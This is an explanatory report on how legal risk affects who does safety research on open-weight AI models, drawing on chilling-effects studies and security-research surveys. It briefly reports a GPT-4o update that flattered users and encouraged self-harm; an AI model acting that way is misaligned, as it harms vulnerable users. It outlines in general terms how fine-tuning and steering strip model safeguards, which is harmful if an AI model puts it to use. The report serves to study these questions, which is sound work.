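# How legal risk affects who does safety research on open AI models

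## Open models, the people who study them, and the laws they face

An open model is an artificial intelligence model that anyone can download and run. The download consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the architecture (the layout of the calculations that use those numbers) make up the working model, so many writers prefer the term "open-weight model". Safety researchers study how open models could cause harm and how to prevent it. They include professors, government scientists, and hobbyists with a good graphics card.

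Several bodies of law apply to safety research on open AI models, and they do not affect everyone equally. Legal risk is the likelihood and consequences of a lawsuit, a prosecution, a penalty or a legal threat, whether or not the claim would succeed. Computer security researchers have faced this risk for decades, but whether it changes who does AI safety research is a newer question.

The alternative to an open model is a hosted model, which users reach only through its owner's servers, in a chat window or through an API (an interface that lets a program send requests). The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes seven levels of access, from most closed to most open. Outsiders cannot use a model at the first level, such as Google's Flamingo. The second level offers access through an app, the third through an API, and the fourth through an API that also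 allows fine-tuning, which means training the model further on one's own data. The fifth level, which includes Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, is the first at which users can download the weights. The sixth adds the training data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

Most of the models that people call "open source" are at the fifth step. Their developers don't release the training data or code, and some, including Meta, attach a licence that limits what users may do. So a model can come with legal terms even when people can examine its internals on a laptop.

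Once a model's weights are released, nobody can recall them. When outside testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and the company could not withdraw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the best hosted ones.

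### What the research involves

A researcher usually starts by downloading the model from a platform such as Hugging Face, sometimes after accepting a licence, and then runs it on their own machine or a rented one. The model's developer cannot see what the researcher asks it or cut off their access. The developer of a hosted model can do both. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), an interview study of people who do red-teaming (testing a model for flaws by trying to make it behave harmfully), one participant had lost access to OpenAI's API in the middle of an evaluation.

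A researcher who has a model's weights can also examine the numbers that pass through the network while it works on an answer. They can change the model too, by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, pruning parts of it, editing particular facts, or steering it by pushing its internal activity in a chosen direction. The purpose is to learn how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, since anyone with bad intentions can download the same file and try the same thing. An outsider may mistake this work for sabotage.

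So far, removing an open model's safeguards takes little effort. Developers of defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack the same defences, the best methods added after a model's main training withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one small update to the model's weights. Even if a model withstood thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break its defences.

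The last stage is publication, when researchers decide how much to release. A paper can describe an attack only in general terms, or it can include the prompts that worked, the training data, the code that automates the attack, or the altered weights. Anyone who downloads those weights gets a model with its safeguards removed. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards.

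Not all of this needs an open model. Attacks by prompt need only a text box, and researchers have shown some fine-tuning attacks through the fine-tuning services that hosted models offer. But other questions are out of reach without weights:

- How bad could a release get? The *Singapore Consensus* holds that a worst-case assessment of an open model has to cover malicious fine-tuning, so the tester must do some. Developers had mostly not reported such tests: gpt-oss was the only leading open model for which Casper and colleagues knew of any from before release.
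- Does it help to keep dangerous material out of the training data? To find out, researchers train a model without the material and then try to teach it back. Early results are good for whole scientific fields, such as biology relevant to weapons, and poor for simple tendencies such as toxic language.
- Where did a model come from? Some methods reconstruct the family tree of modified models from their weights alone.

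Researchers who download a model's weights can also keep using it after its owner shuts down the hosted version. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74,029 papers in language research. Of the papers that used hosted models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, about a third relied on at least one version that its owner had since shut down. For 1,348 papers, every such model was gone, so nobody can rerun those experiments through an official interface.

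### Who does it

Nobody appears to have published a count of safety papers on open models broken down by authors' employer or country. Existing figures cover either safety research or the use of open models, so any estimate of the overlap is a guess.

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a project that tracks emerging technology, estimates that about 45,000 articles related to AI safety came out between 2018 and 2023. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30% of them, European authors to 18% and Chinese authors to 12%, though the count omits articles published only in Chinese. Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produced the most. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) covers only ten conferences and counts 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, with safety's share of all papers rising from 0.5% to 6.4%. The gap between the two totals partly reflects its much narrower definition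 of safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which divides credit for each paper among its authors, attributes 438 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI to academic institutions and 255 to companies between January 2020 and March 2025.

Dong and colleagues found that 54% of language-research papers since 2023 used at least one open model. The share was about 56% in the United States, 68% in China and 74% in Hong Kong. The typical model had around eight billion weights, small enough to run on a single good consumer graphics card. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) report in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that American and Chinese researchers engage with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, so nationality seems to matter little to the choice of model. Funding may matter more. In a study of 104,226 scientific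 papers, *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) found that public funding is associated with more use of open models and cloud credits from industry with less, though they do not claim a causal link.

If those patterns hold for safety work too, academics and Chinese labs should make up a large share of those studying open models. This is an inference from data on related research, and it does not cover hobbyists, who mostly do not publish at conferences.

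People from these groups also work together. Casper and colleagues' paper on open-model safety had 22 authors from universities in several countries, nonprofits such as the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI, the hosting company Hugging Face, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Although they worked on the same paper, they would not all turn to the same lawyer if they received a legal threat.

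**Academics** can consult their university's lawyers, but those lawyers represent the university. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, which covers US law for people who look for flaws in computer systems, warn that university counsel may not understand the research and may advise against it if it carries any legal risk. Professors and students who want independent advice can try a law-school clinic, such as Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, or ask the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights nonprofit, for a referral. A professor could lose grants and the university's support. A doctoral student could lose years of work, and one from abroad may also have a visa to consider. People who dislike research at a public university can also use open-records laws to demand the emails of the staff who do it.

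**Independent researchers** have no university, company or government employer behind them. They must pay for their own lawyer or find one who will work for little or nothing. The Security Research Legal Defense Fund, which Park and Albert mention, may help. These researchers risk their own savings and time, and in a criminal case they also risk prison and a criminal record.

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the best description of why people attack language models without being paid. It draws on interviews with 28 people who were attacking the models and sharing the results. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions and asked each one for further names. The group included professors, a penetration tester (someone paid to break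 into computer systems), an artist, a student, someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm and someone unemployed. Some worked on professional red teams at large companies, but most of the 28 did it mainly for its own sake and in their own time. Curiosity and fun were common reasons, and one participant wondered why it should need a purpose beyond fun. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested these systems in the open, and a few hoped it would get them hired. Outside the professional teams, a single attack usually took between fifteen minutes and an afternoon.

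The study is a limited guide to open-model research. Its examples come mainly from hosted chatbots, and prompting is less demanding than fine-tuning a model. The interviewers also sought out people who shared their methods publicly, so the sample would have excluded anyone who kept their methods private, for legal or other reasons.

**Nonprofit evaluators** pay their researchers and lawyers from the same budget, which comes largely from grants, donations or contracts. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which gathers safety papers from a list of 35 labs and some individual authors, includes the nonprofits METR, Redwood Research, Palisade Research and FAR.AI. A lawsuit that a large company would easily absorb could use up a small nonprofit's research money for the year. Nonprofits that also test hosted models need to keep the goodwill of the developers who give them access.

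**Company staff** have in-house counsel and an employer who will normally defend work it ordered. A developer needs nobody's permission to test its own release, but a security firm testing someone else's model is in much the same legal position as any other outsider, and has more money to lose in a lawsuit. Employees mainly risk losing their jobs, and the company's lawyers will put the company first if its interests conflict with the employee's.

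Government institutes rely on the state's lawyers. The UK AI Security Institute appears most often in this literature. Its staff could lose their careers and must keep official secrets, but a private company would probably hesitate to sue them over an authorised test.

**Foreign labs** here are labs outside the United States, whose laws come up most often in this field. Their researchers work for universities or companies whose lawyers know the local law, so they have to pay for outside advice on American law. Park and Albert note that some US statutes are written as though they applied worldwide. American courts cannot directly enforce these statutes abroad, but a lab in Shanghai or Zurich that appears to break one could still lose American co-authors and access to American conferences and hosting platforms. Foreign labs also answer to their own governments.

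### The laws in outline

Park and Albert observe that legal risk tends to come more from the mundane parts of a project, such as how someone got a copy of the software, than from its clever parts. They also distinguish civil from criminal liability. In a civil case, usually brought by a private party, a court can order the loser to pay money or to stop doing something. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes, and a conviction can mean a fine, prison and a criminal record. The definitions below follow US law, but many other countries have the same kinds of rules.

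**Contract and licence terms.** Contract law holds people to the terms they have agreed to. For an open model, these are usually the terms of the licence that comes with the download. If copyright protects the licensed material, the licence also gives the owner's permission to copy and modify it. Breaking some of its conditions can then be copyright infringement as well as breach of contract.

The main US anti-hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which punishes access to computers without authorization. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Both laws allow civil suits as well as prosecution.

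**Liability for harm.** A person who carelessly injures someone can owe them compensation, even if there was no contract between them and no crime. Researchers mostly worry that a stranger will do damage with a tool or altered model they published. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be liable for the harm when people modify open models for harmful ends.

**Export controls** restrict sending certain goods, software and technical information to other countries, either by banning it or by requiring a government licence. US law also counts giving controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, even a colleague in the same office, as an export, called a "deemed export". The Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of organisations to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence.

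**Sanctions** depend on who the other party is, and can forbid dealings that would be legal with anyone else. The US Treasury publishes the best-known list, the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list, which names people and organisations with whom Americans may have almost no dealings. Other sanctions cover a country's government or much of its economy.

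## How legal risk can change who does research

A law can change research without anyone going to court, because researchers change their plans to avoid legal risk. They may quit or never start, switch topics, move to another country or employer, or withhold their names or findings. Developers may also release fewer open models, which leaves outside researchers with less to study.

### Five effects

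Most of these effects appeared among scientists involved in a political dispute over sex research. In 2003 Republican members of the US Congress questioned ten grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for studies of sexual behaviour. A committee staffer then sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 scientists. The NIH reviewed the grants and defended them all, and nobody lost funding. About three years later, Kempner asked the scientists how the episode had changed their work (*The Chilling Effect*, 2008). Of the 162 people involved, 82 completed the survey.

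One of the 82 left academic research altogether. It is harder to find examples of people who never start, because they leave no record. A student who wants to fine-tune an open model on harmful examples, for instance, might give up because they can't work out whether the licence allows it.

Switching topic was more common. About 17% dropped studies or chose not to renew them, and another 7% reframed their work to make it less sensitive. One researcher stopped studying single people with minority sexual preferences and switched to married heterosexual couples.

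Three scientists moved, one of them abroad. The other two left posts where they had to raise their own salaries from grants and took research jobs with guaranteed pay. All three could keep doing research, so a worldwide count of researchers would not show the change.

The most common tactic, used by 51%, was to hide a study's subject by removing words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later grant applications. Most considered this cosmetic, though some complained that it made new work harder to find. Someone who studies open models could go further by posting an altered model under a false name or keeping a working attack private.

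Legal risk can also lead developers to release fewer models, an effect with no equivalent in Kempner's study. If a company's lawyers expect lawsuits over what strangers do with modified copies, the company may keep its next model behind an API. Its own staff can still examine and retrain the model, but academics and hobbyists can't, however much risk they are willing to take. There is a rough parallel in microbiology. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress made it harder to obtain pathogens that could serve as weapons. Moseman reported in *Study*, a short piece for Discover magazine, that the rules also slowed down scientists who worked on those pathogens.

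Kempner's percentages are a poor guide to how often legal risk would have these effects, because the scientists feared for their reputations and future grants, and nobody was threatening to sue or prosecute them.

### Less research, or different researchers

A chilling effect occurs when people drop, change or hide lawful and useful work for fear of legal trouble. A composition effect is a change in which groups do the research. The two often occur together, but either can happen alone. If every group cuts its work by a third, the total falls but each group's share stays the same. If hobbyists quit and universities hire enough people to replace them, universities do a larger share of the same amount of research.

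Anthrax research grew after 2001 even though it became more expensive. *Pathogen Security*, an article about the rules on dangerous pathogens, describes a study in which Dias and colleagues counted papers from before and after the rules took effect. Funding and the number of papers per year both rose markedly, but papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola. They also fell from 26 to 17 for *Klebsiella*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover, so something besides regulation was raising costs. Author turnover also rose in the regulated fields, but not among *Klebsiella* researchers. Some foreign institutions dropped out of the American networks, while others became closer partners.

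Funding and regulation increased together, output rose, and the people doing the research changed. Moseman noted that the laws did not appear to deter new scientists from entering the field. It is hard to tell how much of the turnover came from the rules, since a large increase in funding also attracts new people.

### A simple cost model

The same law can deter one group much more than another. A simple model shows how. A person goes ahead with a project if its value to them is greater than

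p × L × (1 − s) + c

where p is the chance of legal action, L is what that action would cost, s is the share of the cost that an employer bears, and c is the price of legal advice beforehand.

The figures in this example are invented. If the probability of legal action (p) is 2% and its cost (L) is $200,000, the expected cost is $4,000. An academic who gets free advice and whose university would bear 90% of the legal cost faces an expected cost of $400. A hobbyist who has no employer to help and pays $3,000 for advice faces $7,000.

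Suppose there are 100 academics and 100 hobbyists, and in each group the value that people place on their projects is spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. The 96 academics whose projects are worth more than $400 to them continue, as do the 30 hobbyists whose projects are worth more than $7,000 to them. Hobbyists fall from 50% of the researchers to 24%.

| Invented scenario | Cost to an academic | Cost to a hobbyist | Academics who continue | Hobbyists who continue | Hobbyists' share |
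| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | $400 | $7,000 | 96 | 30 | 24% |
| Chance of legal action halved | $200 | $5,000 | 98 | 50 | 34% |
| Free advice for hobbyists | $400 | $4,000 | 96 | 60 | 38% |
| A fund bears 90% of hobbyists' legal costs, but not advice | $400 | $3,400 | 96 | 66 | 41% |
| Both free advice and the fund | $400 | $400 | 96 | 96 | 50% |

Halving the chance of legal action raises the hobbyists' share only to 34%, because advice still costs them $3,000. Safe harbors (promises not to pursue researchers who keep to stated conditions) mainly lower that chance, so they lose much of their benefit if a hobbyist needs a lawyer to understand the conditions.

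Under the original figures, 126 of the 200 people continue their work. If everyone had faced the same cost of $3,700, 63 academics and 63 hobbyists would have continued, which is also 126, but hobbyists would still make up half the field. The total alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the mix of researchers has changed.

One obvious fault of the model is that the hobbyist pays $3,000 for legal advice that leaves p at 2%. Without the lawyer, the hobbyist's expected cost would be only $4,000. Real advice might lower the risk, but at this price it would have to cut p to 0.5% to pay for itself. The formula also leaves out that people might buy advice because they don't know p.

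The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $200,000 as no worse than a certain bill for $4,000. People who buy insurance consider the risk worse, and someone with modest savings has good reason to agree. The model therefore probably underestimates how much legal risk deters hobbyists.

And p need not be the same for everyone, because a company that sues to silence a critic can choose its target. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the introduction to a book by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney, recounts how two professors at the University of Denver came to call such cases "strategic lawsuits against public participation", or SLAPPs, in the 1980s, after seeing construction companies threaten citizens who criticised them over environmental damage. A company that only wants silence might prefer a target who can't afford to fight, while one that wants damages would look for somebody with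 money.

Employers also can't take over every kind of legal risk. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes the case of Foral, a graduate student who was told to clear out some anthrax-infected tissue and kept part of it, thinking the instruction meant to save the useful samples and destroy the rest. Supervisors told investigators that keeping such specimens was ordinary practice, but federal prosecutors still charged Foral under the Patriot Act. A university can pay for a student's defence, but the student would still bear any conviction. For criminal risk, then, s may be much lower than 0.9 even for academics, and the gap between them and hobbyists should be smaller than in the table.

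### Do people weigh costs like this?

The formula is close to the standard account of chilling effects in American law. In *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, Schauer (1978) described chilling as a form of deterrence in which people hold back from lawful speech or conduct because they fear a fine, prison, civil liability or the loss of a government benefit. Courts make mistakes, so a rational person who is sure their conduct is lawful must still consider that a court may disagree. Defending a case is also expensive, even for a defendant who wins. Schauer treated the subject as a branch of decision theory, the study of how rational people choose under uncertainty.

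Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, argues that people mostly don't respond to legal risk by weighing costs against benefits. Many don't know what the law is, and those who do often fail to make the comparison. A review of research on criminal deterrence found that deterrence had "modest to negligible" effects. Kinsley (2020), in *Chill*, similarly argues that the courts' doctrine on chilling effects relies on faulty assumptions about what people know and whether they conform. A researcher who has never heard of DMCA section 1201 won't give up a project because of it.

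Penney's own explanation is social conformity. When people are unsure what to do, they look at what others do or approve of and follow it. In a classic demonstration from the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but seemed to move. People who judged it alone gave varying answers, but when people called out their answers in groups, the answers converged. They kept to the group's answer even when alone again. Unclear law can create similar uncertainty. In experiments by Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel, the vaguer a legal rule was, the more people relied on social norms to decide how to act.

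Penney also points to a fall in Wikipedia traffic in June 2013, when newspapers published Edward Snowden's leaks about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Views of 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "dirty bomb", fell by about 25% that month, with one outlier removed. Views had been rising month by month before the leaks and began to decline afterward. Three comparison groups of articles showed no similar drop. Reading Wikipedia is legal and there were no reports of arrests for it, so Penney concludes that fear of legal harm can't explain the fall.

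That conclusion seems too strong. Penney accepts elsewhere in the article that people might avoid police surveillance because they fear a wrongful accusation, and someone reading about dirty bombs could easily have that fear. The Wikipedia figures show that people can change their behaviour when the legal risk is tiny, but not whether those people were conforming or were just bad at estimating p.

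Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, made a more direct comparison by surveying internet users about how they would react to several hypothetical situations. A personal legal threat had the most effect on what people said they would do, followed by surveillance by a government or company, and then a new law about online speech. Citizen Lab's *Jon Penney on the Chilling Effects of Online Surveillance* (2017) gives the sample as over 1,200 people. The 2022 article gives it as over twelve thousand, which is probably a slip.

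Penney expected this order because a personal threat makes people more aware of the norm of obeying the law. But a letter from a lawyer also raises the chance of a lawsuit, so Schauer's account leads to the same prediction. Penney plots the results as a "chilling effects curve" that rises as the threat becomes more personal, and suggests using it to predict chilling in other settings. The curve is a quadratic fitted to three levels of personalisation, and a quadratic can pass through any three points, so its exact shape provides little evidence.

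A better test would change the costs while keeping the norms the same. If hobbyists got free lawyers and many more of them went ahead with their research, that would support the cost model. If few did until they saw respected people doing the same work openly, that would support Penney's view. None of the studies here ran such a test.

The answer would affect which open-model researchers to worry about. A hobbyist in a busy online group that swaps attacks might carry on because others are doing the same, and Penney notes that a group's norms can push people towards extreme behaviour as well as silence. A lone graduate student in a cautious department might give up sooner, despite having access to the university's lawyers. A company or nonprofit evaluator can ask a lawyer to estimate the risk and then decide whether to accept it, so the cost model probably describes organisations better than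 individuals.

Penney's book lists four things that make chilling effects worse: observation, uncertainty, personal threats, and the power of whoever makes those threats. Researchers who run a model on their own machines have little reason to feel watched until they publish. If Penney is right about observation, legal risk should deter publication more than it deters experiments.

The 2017 survey also contains some evidence that legal risk affects some groups more than others, though its respondents were internet users rather than researchers. Women and younger people were more likely to report being chilled and less likely to take steps to defend themselves. People were also chilled when others in their social networks received legal threats. One legal threat to a well-known hobbyist might therefore affect dozens of other people, and if they are mostly young, the field would lose young people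 in particular.

### Defiance and recklessness

Some people respond to a threat with defiance. Around 10% of the scientists in Kempner's survey felt only pride on learning that they were on the list, and another 37% felt pride mixed with anxiety and anger. Several called it a badge of honour. In the model, the threat had increased the project's value to them. A hobbyist with a project worth $6,000 to them would give up if faced with a $7,000 cost, but would carry on if defiance added $2,000 to the project's value.

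Kempner found that the emboldened scientists censored themselves too, so a scientist can be proud in public and still cautious in a grant application. Defiance could still change the character of a field. Many of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed attacked language models for fun. If legal risk drives out the nervous hobbyists, those who remain will tend to like risk and may not be the most careful about what they publish.

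The law should deter some work, such as stripping the safeguards from a capable model and posting the weights without checking what the model can now do. Schauer called such deterrence "benign" and reserved "chilling" for the loss of protected activity. The distinction is less clear in practice. Penney suggests considering, among other things, how much harm the chilling does, whether it silences people who already have little power, and whether it comes from a democratically enacted law or an unaccountable company. On that view, a company's threat to a student deserves more suspicion than a statute against the same conduct.

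Laws that deter abuse can also make people more willing to participate. *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) argues that threats and stalking silence their targets at least as directly as the fear of government punishment silences speakers. In Penney's 2017 survey, laws against cyberbullying seemed to make women more willing to share things online. A rule against using open models to harass people might likewise help some researchers who would otherwise have become targets stay in the field.

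Judging by the cost model, legal risk seems to deter careful hobbyists more than reckless ones, because only careful hobbyists pay for advice. With the invented figures, careful hobbyists face a cost of $7,000 and 30% of them continue, while reckless ones face $4,000 and 60% continue. This reverses only if reckless work is much more likely to end in legal action, or if advice makes careful work much safer. If advice costs $3,000, careful hobbyists' risk of legal action must be at least 1.5 percentage points lower than reckless hobbyists' for their total cost to be no higher.

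### Counting people who have left

A survey of active researchers, the usual way to find out whether legal risk matters, reaches only those who decided to go ahead. In the worked example, 126 people continued and 74 gave up, 70 of them hobbyists. If a survey asked the 126 whether legal risk had made them quit, all of them would answer no, and the 74 who did quit would not be asked. The survey would show a field that is 24% hobbyists, with no sign that the share had once been higher.

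Surveys of computer security researchers and interviews with people who attack AI models in public can miss people whom legal risk kept out of the field. Active researchers can report that they changed a project or hid a result, and they may know somebody who quit, but they can't report on people they never met.

Court records can miss the effects of legal threats. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales* (2015) reports two surveys of online journalists, many of whom work without an in-house lawyer. Most of their encounters with defamation and privacy law took place outside the courts, and few led to a formally recorded legal action. Court records would likewise not show that a researcher had deleted a model after a threatening email.

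Kempner had an advantage because the list of scientists existed before the controversy began. People on it could quit research and still receive the survey, which is how the study found someone who had. But only 51% replied, and four of those 82 respondents (5%) reported leaving research or moving because of the controversy. The true figure for the whole list could be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the 80 nonrespondents did so, to 52%, if all of them did. It is probably near the low end, but people who have left a field have less reason to answer questions about it.

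Even a complete list of grant-holders would leave out anyone who never applied. To estimate how many people never start, researchers need to count newcomers before and after the law, both in the field it affected and in a similar field it did not, as Dias and colleagues did using *Klebsiella* research as the comparison. For hobbyists who study open models, that would mean counting people who publish under changing usernames or publish nothing at all.

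## What computer security research shows about legal risk

Computer security researchers look for flaws in other people's products, and the owners sometimes respond with legal threats. In the best-known case, a music industry group invited the public to try to break its digital watermarks, hidden signals meant to control the copying of songs. A team from Princeton broke them and wrote a paper explaining how. After the group warned them about the DMCA, the researchers withdrew the paper from a conference, then presented it elsewhere later that year. *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017) dates the threat to 2000, but the newspaper article it cites appeared in April 2001.

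Advocates of legal reform repeated stories like this for years, and the software industry reasonably replied that a few stories don't prove much. When the US Copyright Office was considering a DMCA exemption for security research, a trade group called the Business Software Alliance objected that the exemption's supporters had "put very little in the record" to show that the law was stopping anyone. It added that almost all software companies already had a process for working with independent researchers. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues set out to check both claims.

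### Asking 75 companies for permission

A researcher who has a company's written consent is in a much stronger position if the company later sues. To find out how easily different people could get that consent, the team recruited two professors and two independent researchers to ask for it. All four had good reputations. The professors had more than 150 papers between them, and both independent researchers had spoken at major security conferences. Three others agreed to take part but then withdrew, two because they feared retribution from companies they dealt with.

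The 75 companies made consumer electronics or software, and ranged from startups to some of the largest firms in the world. The team assigned companies to the four requesters largely at random. Each requester sent nearly the same email from their usual account, asking to test the security of one named product. About half of the emails mentioned the DMCA, but mentioning it made no statistically significant difference. If a company didn't reply, the professors and the European independent followed up with a letter to its legal department, but the American independent did not.

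Fifteen companies gave permission, five refused, and ten began discussions that lapsed without a decision. The team broke off contact with six more, mostly because the company wanted a phone call and the study allowed only written answers. The other 39 never replied.

For the main analysis, the team dropped the six broken-off conversations and 16 companies that had neither replied nor received a follow-up letter. In the remaining 53 cases, companies granted 13 of the professors' 33 requests and 2 of the independents' 20. If companies treated both groups alike, a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028).

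Based on those figures, the professors were about four times as likely as the independents to get permission, but the paper also gives the figure as "six times". It doesn't explain the difference, but the higher figure fits the full set of 75 companies. The team dropped 16 companies that didn't reply, all of them assigned to the independents, which raises the independents' apparent success rate.

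| Requests counted | Granted to professors | Granted to independents | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 53 analysed | 13 of 33 (39%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 3.9 |
| All 75 | 13 of 38 (34%) | 2 of 37 (5%) | 6.3 |
| All 75, ignoring any permission that followed a letter | at least 9 of 38 (24%) | 2 of 37 (5%) | at least 4.4 |

The last row accounts for the unequal follow-up. Letters produced only four replies, all to professors. Even if all four led to permission, professors still received permission at least nine times by email alone.

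A more serious problem is that the study had only four requesters, two in each group, so it can't separate the effect of a university post from the effect of being a particular well-known professor. The companies differed too. In the analysed cases, 15 of the professors' 33 companies had a public policy on reporting flaws, compared with 3 of the independents' 20, and companies with a policy said yes somewhat more often. But the independents approached more privately held companies, which also said yes more often. Neither pattern was statistically significant. The direction of the gap is believable, but the exact ratio isn't a reliable guide to other fields.

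Thirteen of the 15 companies attached conditions to their permission. Twelve asked for advance warning of the findings, four wanted editorial control over the published report, and two required a non-disclosure agreement. Some bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting flaws, have similar terms. According to USENIX's *Everything Old Is New Again*, a summary of a conference talk, companies sometimes accept reports only from people who sign confidentiality agreements, which can stop researchers from ever publishing. A researcher may therefore have to keep findings secret to be protected from a lawsuit.

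The trade group's claim about "almost all" companies looks wrong, at least for consumer products at the time. Only a fifth of the companies gave permission, and about a third of the companies in the analysis had a public policy.

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues describe academics as "doubly favored", because companies treat them better and universities shield them from personal liability. Their experiment supports only the first claim. It also can't show whether independent researchers who get no answer give up or go ahead anyway. Open AI models may narrow the gap in how companies treat the two groups, since a model's licence gives the same permission to everyone who downloads it. A hobbyist would need to write to the developer only to do something the licence doesn't allow.

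### What researchers say about their own choices

The same team also invited 1,369 people who had posted on security mailing lists to take a survey, and got usable answers from 110 (8%). The invitation described a study of the challenges researchers face and didn't mention the law, so it should have attracted fewer people with legal grievances.

To avoid leading the respondents, the team listed legal concerns alongside four other possible reasons for not studying a product: it wasn't popular enough, the data wasn't available, the computing power wasn't available, or the work would take too long. Just over 38% agreed that legal concerns had stopped them from studying a target. People were 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with this reason as with the others. Slightly more people than average also disagreed strongly, so legal risk seems to matter a lot to some researchers and hardly at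 all to others, as one would expect if the risk falls unevenly. But the team didn't ask respondents who employed them, so the survey can't show which groups the risk falls on.

When asked more directly, 49% said they had feared legal action over their research. About half of those, or roughly a quarter of the whole sample, said the fear had led them to drop or change a project. Twenty-two per cent had received a legal threat, and two people (under 2%) had been defendants in court.

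These answers aren't fully consistent. A quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also said that legal concerns had led them to avoid a target. Perhaps they saw avoiding a litigious company as common sense rather than fear. The share of researchers who had changed their plans could be from about 26% to 38%, depending on which question is used.

The written comments resemble what Kempner heard from sex researchers. More than 15 people had abandoned work on a target. One destroyed their notes, another "sat on a vuln for a decade", and several released their findings anonymously. A few were defiant, including one who took a threat as a reason to do "the exact opposite" of what the company wanted.

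A larger survey is often cited alongside this one, but it measured something different. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, brought companies and researchers together to discuss how to report flaws. A volunteer working group from those talks surveyed 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States, for NTIA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* (2016). Sixty per cent said the threat of legal action was a reason they might not work with a vendor (the company that makes the product) to disclose a flaw.

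That question is about what people do after they have found a flaw. Someone who answers yes has already done the research and might still publish it without contacting the vendor. 92% of the respondents usually reported flaws to the vendor or through an intermediary, and only 4% usually kept them secret. The working group concluded that fear of legal action was "not a barrier per se", though it could push people away from their usual way of reporting.

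About half of the respondents worked independently at least some of the time, and 42% did research for a company. The findings do not break down the 60% figure by employer. The working group publicised the survey through the press, social media and personal contacts, and expected to reach mostly people who had already dealt with disclosure.

### What happens when the threats arrive

Interviews are good for explaining how a problem works, but they can't show how common it is. For *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain, all chosen because they had experience of legal risk. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. Eight lawyers and other professionals, who between them had helped thousands of researchers, also took part. The interviews lasted 54 hours in total,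 according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by the advocacy project disclose.io.

Researchers in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) mentioned contract law far more often than any other area of law. Next came the CFAA, a US anti-hacking law, followed by the DMCA, defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Contract law comes up because many ordinary tests break a website's terms of service, and some terms restrict what people may publish about the product. Fraud comes up when researchers use fake accounts, for example to see which adverts a platform shows to different kinds of people.

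Earlier interviews put more emphasis on the statutes. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* reports that Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, interviewed twenty researchers, who named the DMCA and the CFAA as sources of risk. With samples this small, the difference may reflect whom each team interviewed. Contract law is probably the better guide for open AI models, since most come with a licence.

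Some of the researchers whom Park and Thomas interviewed were "stockpiling", which means finding flaws and keeping them secret for fear of legal trouble. Stockpiling keeps the findings from the public, and other people may want to steal or buy them. *Above the Parapets* says that three participants received offers of "life-changing money" for their stockpiles and their silence. One said they were tempted but didn't sell.

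A stockpile of attacks on open models might stay useful for longer than a stockpile of software flaws. A software company can make a secret flaw less useful by sending out an update that fixes it, but the developer of an open model can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

The interviews also give reason to doubt that universities protect their staff. Participants who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. Some universities had defended their researchers well, but participants' experiences with institutional lawyers were more often bad than good. One researcher described a university that shut down whole research programmes and laid people off under political pressure.

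This is consistent with the finding that companies are more willing to cooperate with professors, because a professor with a timid university may still be better off than a hobbyist with no institution. Together, the two studies suggest that company staff have the most protection and independent researchers the least, with academics in between, though no study here compared all three groups directly. The cost model's assumption that a university would bear 90% of an academic's legal costs now looks high.

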